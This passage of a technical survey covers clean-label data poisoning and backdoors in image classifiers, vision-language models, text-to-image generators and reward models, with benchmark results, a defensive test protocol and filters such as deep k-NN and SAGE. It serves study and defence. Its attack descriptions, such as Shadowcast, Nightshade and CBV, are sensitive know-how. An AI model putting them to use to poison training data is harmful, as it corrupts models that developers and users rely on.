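To find out how the poisons work, the investigators examine the 50 pictures in the feature space of the public extractor from which training started. Most of the pictures lie closer to the airplane photograph than to other frogs, although they look like ordinary frogs. This points to feature collision. If they had lain among the other frogs, gradient matching would have remained possible. To show that someone made the pictures for this purpose, the investigators would still need evidence of where they came from, such as the original, unaltered photographs.

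## Collisions in the image encoders of vision-language and image-generating models

Collisions work best when the feature extractor is frozen, and freezing it is common practice again in vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers typically start from a pretrained extractor, called a vision encoder, and train only other parts of the system, such as the language model. Many of these encoders are public, including CLIP, which learned from captioned images to give a picture and its description similar vectors. An outsider can download such an encoder and compute exactly the features that the developer's model will receive.

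### A caption in place of a label

Suppose an attacker wants a model to mistake a car's engine warning light for its low-fuel light. In Shadowcast, the attacker alters a photograph of a low-fuel light until the encoder $F$ represents it almost like a photograph of an engine light. To do this, the attacker uses the pixel-limited search from Poison Frogs, with a limit of 8 levels out of 255. A vision-language model describes the original low-fuel photograph, and a second language model rewrites the description so that it clearly mentions low fuel. The poison consists of the altered photograph and this caption, which match as far as a person can tell.

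During fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each word $t_k$ of a caption from the earlier words and the image's features. Its loss on a poison $p$ is

$$-\sum_{k} \log P_\theta\big(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1},\, F(p)\big).$$

When the encoder is frozen, the image affects the loss only through $F(p)$. A perfect collision is therefore still equivalent to a mislabelled target, with a caption about low fuel as the wrong label. The rotating boundary does not carry over, because the model has no fixed set of classes. Instead, training makes words about low fuel more probable whenever the language model receives features typical of an engine light.

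The attacker pairs the base images with many different photographs of engine lights, so the association can extend to photographs the attacker has never seen. Nobody alters the user's photograph. Shadowcast is therefore subpopulation poisoning, not a backdoor, under the distinction drawn in the previous section.

### What 50 poisons did to LLaVA

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 3,500 captioned images and between 5 and 200 poisons. They tested each attack on 200 new photographs. With about 30 poisons, the model gave the wrong answer more than 60 per cent of the time. With about 50, it mistook engine lights for low-fuel lights in over 80 per cent of cases and Donald Trump for Joe Biden in over 95 per cent. The model's scores on two standard benchmarks barely changed.

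Captions can also train a model to argue for a claim. In one test, the poisoned model called a hamburger with fries healthy and listed the nutrients in vegetables it reported in the image. In another, it described playing video games as good for children's physical health. The clean model already did this for roughly half of the test images, so a success rate near 50 per cent on that task would not show that the poisons had any effect.

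Poisons made on two other models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, were less effective against LLaVA-1.5, which has a different vision encoder. Adding more poisons usually made the attack more effective, except when the attacker used MiniGPT-v2 to promote junk food. Compressing the training images as JPEG files stopped the attack from working well in only one of the four tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether Shadowcast is clean-label. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CBV*, call it dirty-label because the attacker writes new captions. But an honest annotator would accept those captions, so it is clean-label in the sense used for classifiers. An assessor should ask who writes the captions, because Xu and colleagues warn that plain descriptions which don't stress the attacker's concept can make the poisons much weaker. An owner who writes the captions independently can therefore weaken the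 attack.

### Nightshade reverses the direction

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) attacks text-to-image models by changing what they draw when a prompt contains a chosen word. To make "dog" produce cats, the attacker takes a photograph of a dog with a caption about a dog and moves the photograph's features towards those of a cat.

The base image here shows the concept under attack, while in Shadowcast it shows the concept that the attacker wants the model to name. This is because the model here takes the caption as input and produces the picture as output.

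Most image-generating models use latent diffusion. An encoder compresses each training image into a smaller array of numbers, and the model learns to recover the array from noise, guided by the caption. If a photograph of a dog has the same compressed form as a photograph of a cat, training on it with its correct caption is equivalent to training on the cat photograph captioned "dog". The model learns which compressed images belong with a word, so again there is no class boundary to move.

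Nightshade makes its poisons in three steps:

1. Choose natural captions that lie close to the word "dog" in the space of a text encoder.
2. Ask a public image generator for "a photo of a cat" to obtain very typical cats.
3. Alter the dog photograph belonging to each caption so that its features approach those of one of the cats, within a limit on how different the result looks.

### How many poisons changed a prompt

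Shan and colleagues trained one model from scratch on a million captioned images and updated three pretrained models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 new images each. The attack succeeded 70 to 80 per cent of the time with 50 poisoned examples and more than 84 per cent of the time with 200. A cruder version of the attack, with openly mismatched captions, had needed 500 to 1,000 examples.

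These rates are based on a looser definition of success than the tests on classifiers. An attack on "dog" succeeds if an automatic classifier assigns the generated image to any other concept, not necessarily "cat". Clean models also produce such images up to 8 per cent of the time.

The poisons compete mainly with images of a single concept, so two hundred can be enough even for models pretrained on hundreds of millions of images. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned images, more than 92 per cent of nouns each appear in less than 0.04 per cent of the captions. The word "dog" appears in about 0.1 per cent. If the same proportion of the 100,000 new images had captions containing "dog", there would be about 100 of them, and 100 poisons would equal them in number.

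When Shan and colleagues trained models from scratch, the number of poisons needed for 90 per cent success grew in proportion to the clean data, averaging 2 per cent of the clean images related to the concept. A model that reproduced its training data in exact proportion would draw the wrong thing only a few per cent of the time. They attribute the much larger effect to the variety of ordinary images, whose gradients partly cancel. The poisons have focused captions and are made to match the encoder's features for typical cats, so their gradients point in similar directions.

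The attacker doesn't need the victim's exact model. With 200 poisons, the success rate was 87 to 96 per cent when attacker and victim used the same model and 72 to 90 per cent when they used different ones. Further training on clean data weakened the effect slowly. One model, poisoned with 500 examples, still failed 84 per cent of the time after training on another 200,000 clean images.

### The spread to related prompts

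A user can't necessarily avoid the poison by rewording the prompt. On Stable Diffusion XL, an attack on one concept also affected others nearby in the text encoder's space:

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Success, 100 poisons | Success, 300 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
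| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

Poisoning "dog" therefore also damages "puppy" and "husky". The rates in the last row are no higher than for a clean model. Poisoning also worsened the output for some prompts whose wording was far from the poisoned concept. For example, after an attack on "fantasy art", the model also failed to imitate the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, but the evidence for this kind of spread consists of example images.

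Poisoning many concepts at once can ruin the whole model. After Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, Stable Diffusion XL scored worse on general measures of quality than an image generator from 2017. The 25,000 poisoned images would be a fifth of the training data if the update still contained 100,000 clean images. A single contributor would rarely control that much of the data, though thousands of artists acting independently might.

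### Protection for artists and its removal

Shan and colleagues intended this use. Artists can ask companies not to collect their work, but a scraper can ignore the request and the artist has no reliable way to find out. If images taken without permission damaged the model, companies would have a reason to comply. The researchers released Nightshade as an app, which people downloaded 250,000 times in five days. They argued that detection would not defeat Nightshade's purpose, because a company that filtered out the protected images would be doing what the artists had asked.

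In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) undermine that argument by cleaning the images instead of discarding them. They trained a detector on examples made with the public protection tools, and it recognised 99.98 per cent of Nightshade images with no false alarms. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), a network reconstructs the added pattern, which is more regular than the picture beneath it, and subtracts it from the image. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) concludes that tools like Nightshade offer a "false sense of protection". Many people may be relying on such tools, since LightShed's project page puts the combined downloads of Nightshade and Glaze, which is meant to stop models from imitating an artist's style, at over 8.8 million.

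Specialised removal tools may not be necessary. In a user study, *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that images processed by GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, suited the intended concept better than LightShed's in 87 to 100 per cent of pairs. LightShed also failed to remove the protection added by Mist, another tool against style imitation. Researchers are still developing protective poisoning, and *DP^2-VL* (2026) applies it to private photographs that someone might use to fine-tune a vision-language model.

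The 99.98 per cent figure may not hold for collision poisons in general, because the detector learned from images made with a public tool, and an attacker with unpublished code provides no such examples. A more common filter, which checks whether a caption fits its image, found 89 per cent of the openly mismatched pairs in Shan's tests but only 47 per cent of the Nightshade poisons. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the filter's different image encoder, in which the collision mostly disappears, so a poisoned image of a dog still matches its caption about a dog.

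### Collisions in human preference data

Newer image generators often go through another training stage, in which people compare pairs of images, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the generator learns to produce images that score well. *The Alignment Illusion* shows how an attacker can use collisions in this stage. Its reward models were small trainable networks on top of frozen encoders, a setup similar to the original dog-and-fish experiment.

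One of the attacks aims to make an image generator draw CEOs as bald. For a prompt about a CEO, the attacker creates three pictures: a good one of a CEO with hair, a poor one of a CEO with hair, and one of a bald CEO. The attacker then moves the good picture's features towards those of the bald CEO and submits the good picture for comparison with the poor one. Annotators should prefer the good picture, but the reward model receives the features of a bald CEO as the preferred ones.

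For a prompt $q$, a winner $x_w$ and a loser $x_l$, the reward model $r$ minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(q, x_w) - r(q, x_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. Here the model learns a ranking. For prompts about a CEO, training raises the score of "bald" features relative to others.

The poisons made up 2 per cent of a preference dataset of about 45,000 comparisons. Across six attack goals and two kinds of reward model, the poisoned models scored the image with the attacker's concept higher in 88 to 100 per cent of test pairs, compared with 8 to 56 per cent for clean models. The best attack on a finished image generator succeeded 96.88 per cent of the time. The attacker must know the encoder and be able to submit images for comparison, and the researchers assume the attacker has access to the annotation process.

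### Hidden triggers in vision-language models

The hidden-trigger backdoor of Saha and colleagues has so far worked less well on vision-language models. Guo and colleagues tested it on four of them, including Qwen-2.5-VL, with 5 per cent of the training data poisoned. The trigger was supposed to make a model report dogs where a photograph showed people, but it succeeded only 6 to 12 per cent of the time. Guo's group suggests that poisons designed for a class label contain too little of the detail that a caption describes.

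Their own method, CBV, succeeded 84 to 88 per cent of the time. Like the older attack, it moves each poison towards a triggered image in CLIP's feature space, but it uses an image generator to repaint the most important part of the picture. It also steers the poison towards the triggered image's caption. Without this text guidance, success on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 86 to 74 per cent. CBV normally uses an optimised pattern over the whole image as its trigger, but an ordinary patch still worked 78 per cent of the time on captions, so the choice of trigger explains little of the gap between CBV and the older attack.

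The comparison is somewhat unfair to that attack. Guo and colleagues ran it themselves for only 300 iterations and limited how far each pixel could change, while CBV can repaint its chosen region freely. The results show that collisions with a triggered image can work in these models, but they don't show that nearly invisible changes are enough.

### The gap to frontier-scale training

None of these experiments trained a model on the scale of the leading commercial systems, so they provide no direct evidence about such training. Shadowcast's 50 poisons made up 1.4 per cent of a small fine-tuning set. At that rate, a set of a million images would need about 14,000 poisons, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether the attack's success depends on the rate or the absolute number of poisons.

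The same caution applies to Nightshade. The three pretrained models had been trained on an average of 986,000 clean images related to each concept. If the 2 per cent relationship held at that scale, an attack on a model trained from scratch would need almost 20,000 poisons per concept. Later training can also weaken the effect. *The Alignment Illusion* first poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that it drew Donald Trump when asked for a joker, then gradually reduced the error by training on clean human preferences. Shan and colleagues did not give their poisoned models this further training.

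These attacks also assume a fixed encoder. If a developer trains a new encoder on web data, its features change during training, so collisions face the same difficulty as in end-to-end training. According to Xu and colleagues, earlier poisoning attacks on encoders like CLIP used mismatched captions instead. A developer who reuses a public encoder has to check where it came from, because classifiers built on a compromised encoder can inherit its backdoor, as in the attacks Abbasi and colleagues describe.

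## Measuring attack success fairly

An attack's success rate depends on the training run as well as the attack, and papers on poisoning have used very different training runs. To measure how much this matters, Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt the original tests of four clean-label attacks and changed one condition at a time. They then compared six attacks under the same rules.

### Changing one condition at a time

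The four rebuilt tests used very different setups. The Poison Frogs test retrained every layer of a small AlexNet, with a 30 per cent overlay of the target and no limit on pixel changes. The Convex Polytope test trained only the last layer of a ResNet-18 on 500 images and allowed pixel changes of up to 25.5 levels. The hidden-trigger test trained the last layer of another AlexNet and used 800 poisons. The test of Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor used a narrow ResNet trained from random weights. The first three tests drew the new training images from the same dataset as the pretraining images, which is unusual for transfer learning.

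For each experiment, Schwarzschild's group ran 100 trials with random targets and classes:

| Condition changed | Poison Frogs | Convex Polytope | Hidden trigger | Clean-label backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 69% | 86% |
| Normalised and augmented images, SGD | 51% | 12% | 11% | 1% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (no change) | 18% | 80% |
| Pixel limit of 8 levels | 7% | 80% | 59% | 10% |
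| Pretraining on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 25% | 2% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 2% | 86% (no change) |
| Target image flipped | 7% | 40% | not tested | not tested |

In the second row, the victim rescales the colour values, randomly crops and flips the training images, and trains with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser for image networks. The paper's main text gives 19 per cent for Convex Polytope in this row, but its appendix gives 12 per cent.

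Schwarzschild's group concludes that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam, but their figures support this only for Convex Polytope. With rescaling, augmentation and Adam, Convex Polytope succeeded 37 per cent of the time and Poison Frogs 42 per cent. Switching to SGD lowered Convex Polytope's success rate to 12 per cent but raised that of Poison Frogs to 51 per cent, a rise that could be due to chance. Most of the drop in Poison Frogs' success therefore came from rescaling and augmentation. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), a review mainly about indiscriminate poisoning, also finds that augmentation affects attacks unpredictably.

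The success rate probably fell from 92 to 7 per cent under the pixel limit because a 30 per cent overlay does not fit within 8 levels. Shafahi and colleagues had already found that their end-to-end attack failed without the overlay.

The choice of classes mattered less than one might suspect. Poison Frogs succeeded 80 per cent of the time on airplanes and frogs, the pair the original paper mostly used, compared with 92 per cent on random pairs.

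### Why a percentage of poisoned data is not enough

Papers often state the attacker's budget as a share of the training set. Schwarzschild's group held that share at 1 per cent and changed the size of the set:

| Training set | Poison Frogs | Convex Polytope | Hidden trigger | Clean-label backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 poisons in 500 images | 46% | 100% | 26% | 6% |
| 50 in 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 50% | 10% |
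| 500 in 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 53% | 92% |

Convex Polytope is the strongest attack in the smallest training set and the weakest in the largest, so a ranking "at 1 per cent poisoning" means little. Reporting only the number of poisons is no better, because it leaves out how many clean images they are mixed with.

The share of the desired class that is poisoned also matters. In the benchmark's from-scratch test on Tiny ImageNet, 250 poisons are only 0.25 per cent of the images but half as many as a class contains.

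Schwarzschild's group searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 class names to find out how many images one contributor could plausibly supply. Among the first 100 results for each name, the largest single source provided between 5 and 14 images. But an attacker may control many sources. *SAGE* cites work showing that someone could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a web-scale image dataset, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired domains.

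A test should also state whether the poisons are added to the clean images or replace some of them. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* notes that replacement makes the attack easier because it removes clean data. Most benchmarks replace images, but an outside contributor can usually only add them.

### Six attacks under common rules

The benchmark draws targets and base images at random but uses the same draws for every attack. Poisons may change each pixel by at most 8 levels, and backdoors may use any patch of 5 by 5 pixels. In the frozen setting on CIFAR-10, the feature extractor is trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other classes, and the attacker controls 25 of 2,500 training images. When the model is trained from scratch, the attacker controls 500 of 50,000. Each result comes from 100 trials, except in the from-scratch test on Tiny ImageNet, which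 uses 25.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: frozen, known | CIFAR-10: frozen, unknown | CIFAR-10: from scratch | Tiny ImageNet: frozen, known | Tiny ImageNet: frozen, unknown | Tiny ImageNet: from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |
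| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

"Known" means that the attacker has the victim's feature extractor, which helps Bullseye Polytope far more than any other attack. The from-scratch figures for CIFAR-10 are averages over three architectures, and the results for each can differ widely. Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching attack, succeeded 45 per cent of the time on ResNet-18, 25 per cent on MobileNetV2 and 8 per cent on VGG11.

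Neither of the benchmark's settings tests end-to-end fine-tuning, so an owner who fine-tunes a whole network can't rely on its figures. The closest evidence is the rebuilt Poison Frogs test, where attack success after retraining all layers was 92 per cent on AlexNet but 4 per cent on ResNet-18.

Small differences in the table are not a sound basis for ranking the attacks, because some of its figures differ from those reported elsewhere. An appendix to the paper gives 16 per cent instead of 22 for Poison Frogs on a known CIFAR-10 extractor, and 2 instead of 10 for the hidden trigger. The online leaderboard kept by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues differs from the table in only one place, giving Poison Frogs 32 per cent instead of 2 on unknown Tiny ImageNet extractors.

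Some of the low success rates may come entirely from the model's ordinary errors. A clean ResNet-18 in the frozen CIFAR-10 setting classifies about 80 per cent of test images correctly. If its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it gives a random target the attacker's desired class about 2 per cent of the time without any poisoning.

### What a low score leaves open

Aghakhani and colleagues reply that training from scratch is a much harder setting for attacks designed for transfer learning, such as their own Bullseye Polytope. They add that Bullseye Polytope still had the highest from-scratch score on Tiny ImageNet, at 44 per cent. That is 11 successes in 25 trials, against 8 for Witches' Brew, so the lead could be due to chance. But their general point is sound, because a low score shows only that one version of an attack failed with one budget.

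The benchmark's own appendix supports them. With the training set still at 2,500 images, Schwarzschild's group gave the attacker more poisons and, in some runs, several surrogate networks:

| Poisons | Collision, one surrogate: known, unknown | Collision, several surrogates: known, unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22%, 7% | not tested |
| 50 | 23%, 7% | 17%, 19.5% |
| 100 | 59%, 5% | 40%, 33% |
| 250 | 93%, 17% | 79%, 69% |

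A larger budget helped the backdoors only slightly, but the success rate of collisions on unknown extractors rose from 7 to 69 per cent when the attacker had ten times the poisons and several surrogates. The paper's description of the gains as almost always small is therefore true only of the backdoors. Few outsiders could supply 250 of 2,500 images, as many as a whole class contains, but an owner who accepts that much outside data should not rely on the 7 per cent figure.

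The two backdoors' success rates of 1 and 2.7 per cent against victims trained from scratch are equally weak evidence about other backdoors. Abbasi and colleagues describe later methods, including Sleeper Agent, that scale to large datasets and work against victims the attacker cannot inspect.

### How many trials, and on how many targets

Suppose an attack succeeds in 18 of 30 trials, or 60 per cent. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with this result. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, with $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence, it is

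$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

Here $z^2/n = 0.128$, the centre is $0.664/1.128 = 0.589$ and the half-width is $0.187/1.128 = 0.165$, so the interval runs from about 42 to 75 per cent. With 60 successes in 100 trials, it would run from 50 to 69 per cent. Zero successes in 20 trials would still be compatible with a true rate of 16 per cent.

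The benchmark paper's own error margins are about half as wide as a 95 per cent interval, because they cover one standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, on either side of the estimate.

The formula assumes independent trials, but retraining 30 times against one airplane image reveals little about success against others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* ran gradient matching on 100 airplane images with each of the nine possible desired classes, and trained eight networks for each of the 900 combinations. The average success rate was 79 per cent. In 59 per cent of the combinations all eight networks made the intended error, so someone who tested a single combination would probably have reported 100 per cent success. In another 17 per cent, at most three of the eight networks made the error.

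The paper also tests whether a target's vulnerability can be predicted from how often clean networks classify it correctly, measured across many networks and all training epochs. For airplanes, gradient matching succeeded 47 per cent of the time on the 50 most consistently recognised images and 94 per cent on the 50 least consistent ones. The score is only a rough guide, however. Over 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with success was −0.14 for gradient matching and −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope, and on Tiny ImageNet it did not predict success consistently.

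The researchers recommend that evaluators report results on the hardest targets, since success there is the best evidence of a strong attack. For an owner, the worst case is an easy target, because an attacker who is free to choose will pick one. Results on easy targets need a control, because the clean network already made the error the attacker wanted in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and desired class.

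### Newer tests

Two recent papers reuse the benchmark's attacks. All the results below use CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, and the gradient-matching figures for hard and easy targets cover only airplanes.

| Test | Poison Frogs, frozen | Bullseye Polytope, frozen | Gradient matching, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 22% | 85% | 45% |
| Hard targets (2025 paper) | 1.2% | 49.8% | 47% |
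| Easy targets (2025 paper) | 28.4% | 94.7% | 94% |
| *SAGE* (2026), limit of 8 levels | 15% | 100% | 75% |

The two frozen-extractor attacks rank in the same order in every row. Gradient matching did much better in *SAGE* than in the original benchmark, although both used 500 poisons and the same pixel limit. *SAGE* ran only 20 trials, but chance would rarely produce a gap of 30 points, so following a shared protocol evidently does not guarantee the same result.

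*SAGE* also tested four newer clean-label backdoors on networks trained from scratch with the same recipe. One was Narcissus, and the other three were versions of Wicked Oddities, which keeps a fixed trigger and selects the most useful images of the desired class to poison. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, the attacks succeeded on 90 to 94 per cent of triggered images. Their triggers did not have to stay within the benchmark's limits, so the comparison with the older backdoors is not exact.

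Clean accuracy doesn't show whether a poisoning attack has worked. Across the nine targeted settings on CIFAR-10, the undefended networks in *SAGE* classified between 94.6 and 94.9 per cent of clean test images correctly, while attack success ranged from 15 to 100 per cent. A single misclassified target barely affects the average, and a backdoor need not affect it at all, because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) therefore measures attack success separately when it tests backdoors on simpler classifiers. Clean accuracy is still worth reporting because it shows whether the victim network is accurate enough to deploy.

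### A protocol for a defensive test

An owner can measure exposure on an isolated copy of the training pipeline:

1. Copy the real pipeline, including the starting weights, frozen layers, optimiser, augmentation and amount of data.
2. Decide in advance what the attacker knows and can contribute. Record the number of poisons, their share of the dataset and of the class, whether they add to or replace clean images, and the pixel limit.
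3. Draw at least 100 targets at random from the inputs that matter, with varied desired classes. Test a separate group that clean networks classify inconsistently, and report it separately.
4. Train matching networks without poisons. Leave out targets that these networks already assign to the desired class.
5. Use an attack suited to the pipeline, such as Bullseye Polytope for a frozen extractor or gradient matching for training from scratch. Adjust it to the pipeline on practice targets, then run it unchanged on the real ones.
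6. For a backdoor, train several poisoned networks and measure the share of triggered images that each one misclassifies. Show the same images to clean networks, because a large patch can cause errors by itself.
7. Report successes and trials as counts with an interval, and give clean accuracy separately. For backdoors, base the interval on the number of networks, since images shown to one network are not independent trials.
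8. To judge a defence, repeat the whole test with the defence in place and retrain the networks.

If an attack fails on all 100 random targets, its true success rate at that budget could still be as high as 3.7 per cent, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval.

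## Removing collision poisons or limiting their effect

An owner who finds that a pipeline is vulnerable can filter the data before training, or train in a way that limits each example's influence on the model. Filters such as RONI, which measure how much each example harms the model, miss poisons that each do little harm. Collision poisons have another weakness, which is that their labels differ from those of their neighbours in the feature space that the attacker used. The poisoned picture of a frog, for example, lies among airplanes in that space.

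### Comparing labels with neighbours

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used this weakness to filter training data in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. The owner computes the features of every training image and finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each. The owner then removes an image unless its label is the most common among its neighbours, or tied for most common.

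Suppose several poisons labelled "frog" lie close together around an airplane target, with many clean airplanes nearby. With $k = 9$ and four poisons, each poison has three other poisons and six airplanes as neighbours. The majority label is "airplane", so the filter removes all four poisons. With eight poisons, each has seven other poisons and only two airplanes as neighbours, so the filter keeps all eight. Raising $k$ to 17 adds eight more airplanes to each poison's neighbours. Airplanes then outnumber poisons ten to seven, and the filter removes all eight poisons.

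Each of $m$ poisons has $m - 1$ poisons and $k - m + 1$ airplanes among its $k$ nearest neighbours, so the filter works if $k > 2(m-1)$. Peri and colleagues recommend the slightly stricter $k > 2m$. The owner doesn't know $m$ and so has to choose a large $k$, but this helps only if the training set contains enough airplanes. If there are eight poisons and only six airplanes, each poison has seven others near it, which outnumber the airplanes, and the filter fails at any $k$.

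With a very large $k$, the defence also removes clean images, because the neighbourhood includes images from other classes. Peri and colleagues suggest a $k$ of one to two times the number of images in the largest class. In their tests, the defence weakened when the target's class had less than about 70 per cent as many images as the others. Duplicating the small class's images until the class sizes matched restored the defence almost completely.

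The first test of the filter used the end-to-end version of Poison Frogs, with 50 blended poisons in each attack. With $k = 5{,}000$, the filter removed 799 of 800 poisons and 0.6 per cent of the clean images. Against Convex Polytope, with $k = 50$, it removed all 510 poisons and 4.3 per cent of the clean images. Every attack had worked without the filter but failed with it, and test accuracy barely changed. A simpler filter, which removes the images farthest from the average of their class, removed 509 of the Convex Polytope poisons but only 395 of the 800 Poison Frogs poisons.

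These results depend on a good feature extractor. Peri and colleagues took the features from networks trained only on clean data. A model owner who trains from scratch on suspect data does not have such a network.

### The filter against Bullseye Polytope

Aghakhani and colleagues tested the same filter on their own attack, using a frozen extractor and a fine-tuning set of 500 images, 50 per class.

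| $k$ | Five poisons: removed, attack success | Ten poisons: removed, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0, 42.5% | 0, 57.75% |
| 1 | 3.2, 20.5% | 4.3, 49.25% |
| 8 | 4.8, 1.25% | 5.7, 31.25% |
| 10 | 5.0, 0% | 6.5, 26.5% |
| 18 | 5.0, 0% | 9.5, 3% |
| 22 | 5.0, 0% | 9.9, 0.25% |

The attack stops working when $k$ reaches about twice the number of poisons, as the calculation predicts. At $k = 22$ the filter removed ten poisons and 21 clean images. Convex Polytope was easier to stop. With five poisons, $k = 1$ cut its success rate from 37.25 to 6.75 per cent.

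Aghakhani and colleagues also confirmed that most poisons pass the vote when they outnumber the images in the target's class. An attacker who can supply that many poisons, such as the 250 in a set of 2,500 that Schwarzschild and colleagues tried, could therefore defeat the vote.

The filter also works less well when the target belongs to none of the model's classes, because no group of clean images surrounds it. When the attacker wanted photographs of flowers classified as ships, the attack still worked 66 per cent of the time at $k = 50$. Stopping it required raising $k$ above 150 and removing more than 70 images, 45 of them clean.

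### Looking for an unusual group within a class

Other filters look for a group of examples that stands out from the rest of its class. For spectral signatures, the owner first trains a model on the suspect data. Let $R(x)$ be the features of an example in that model, $\hat R$ their average over all examples with the same label, and $v$ the direction in which those features vary most. The score is

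$$\big(\langle R(x) - \hat R,\; v \rangle\big)^2 ,$$

and the owner removes the examples with the highest scores. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports that this removed many, and often all, of the poisons in ordinary backdoor attacks. After retraining, the error rate on triggered images was within 1 per cent of a clean network's. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the same procedure for models of computer code.

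Activation clustering, introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), divides each class's features into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. The idea is that a model recognises a clean frog by its frog features, but an airplane mislabelled as a frog by its airplane features together with the trigger. However, the method always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* adds that poisons with a subtle trigger, such as a single changed pixel, may not separate well from clean images.

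Collision poisons can escape both filters because there are too few of them. Suppose the average poison lies 5 units from the average frog in feature space. Clean frogs have a variance of 1 in that direction and 4 in the direction in which they vary most. If a share $q$ of the class consists of poisons with the same spread, the variance towards the poisons becomes

$$1 + 25\,q(1 - q).$$

With 100 poisons among 900 images, this is about 3.5, still below 4, so spectral signatures would score images along the natural direction, in which the poisons look ordinary. The share of poisons would have to exceed 14 per cent before the method used the right direction. This may be why spectral signatures found so few of Saha and colleagues' hidden-trigger poisons, which were also 100 among 900 images.

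Training can also move the poisons in feature space before the owner examines them. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained a whole network, their poison no longer stood out from the other frog images.

### What inspectors miss

Professional annotators missed over 86 per cent of clean-label poisons in a study cited by *SAGE*, so checking images by hand cannot replace a filter.

This is a problem for the many defences that compare suspect data with a reference set of clean examples. According to *SAGE*, the performance of five such defences collapsed when less than 1 per cent of the reference set was poisoned. One of them did worse than random selection with a single poison among 100 reference images.

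*How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) proposes Meta-Sift, which chooses the reference set automatically. It relies on a model trained only on clean data having a high loss on poisons. This fits feature collision, since such a model would classify a frog with the features of an airplane as an airplane. Meta-Sift goes through the data twice, takes minutes and can confidently identify about 5 per cent of a dataset as clean. This subset gives other defences a starting point, but the method does not determine whether the remaining 95 per cent is clean.

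### Starting from a few confirmed poisons

SAGE needs far fewer reference examples because it also uses poisons that an expert has already confirmed. By default, it uses 22 images on CIFAR-10, with two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons. That is too few to train a classifier, so SAGE only measures how similar each suspect image is to the reference examples.

The similarity comes from a separate feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100. Let $\text{sim}(x, x_j)$ be the cosine of the angle between the features of a suspect image $x$ and a verified image $x_j$, and let $g_j$ be 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The score is a weighted average,

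$$\hat g(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(x, x_j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(x, x_j)}} ,$$

and the owner removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. The number $\tau$, learned with the extractor, sets how much the closest matches dominate.

If $x$ has similarity $a$ to both poisons and $b$ to all 20 clean images, the score reaches 0.5 when $a - b = \ln(10)/\tau$. The poisons must be clearly more similar to $x$ because the clean images outnumber them ten to one. The paper gives $\tau$ as about 13.0 in one table and 3.5 in another for what appear to be the same settings, so the required gap is either 0.18 or 0.65.

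The researchers tested SAGE on the three targeted attacks from the benchmark, with 500 poisons among 50,000 images. It found between 480 and 500 of the poisons on average and removed 1.5 to 2 per cent of the data in total. After this filtering, Poison Frogs and Bullseye Polytope never succeeded, and gradient matching succeeded in at most 5 per cent of trials. The table compares SAGE with other filters at a pixel limit of 16 levels. EPIC removes examples during training if their gradients are isolated from the others.

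| Defence | Bullseye Polytope: poisons found, images removed | Attack success | Gradient matching: poisons found, images removed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | – | 95% |
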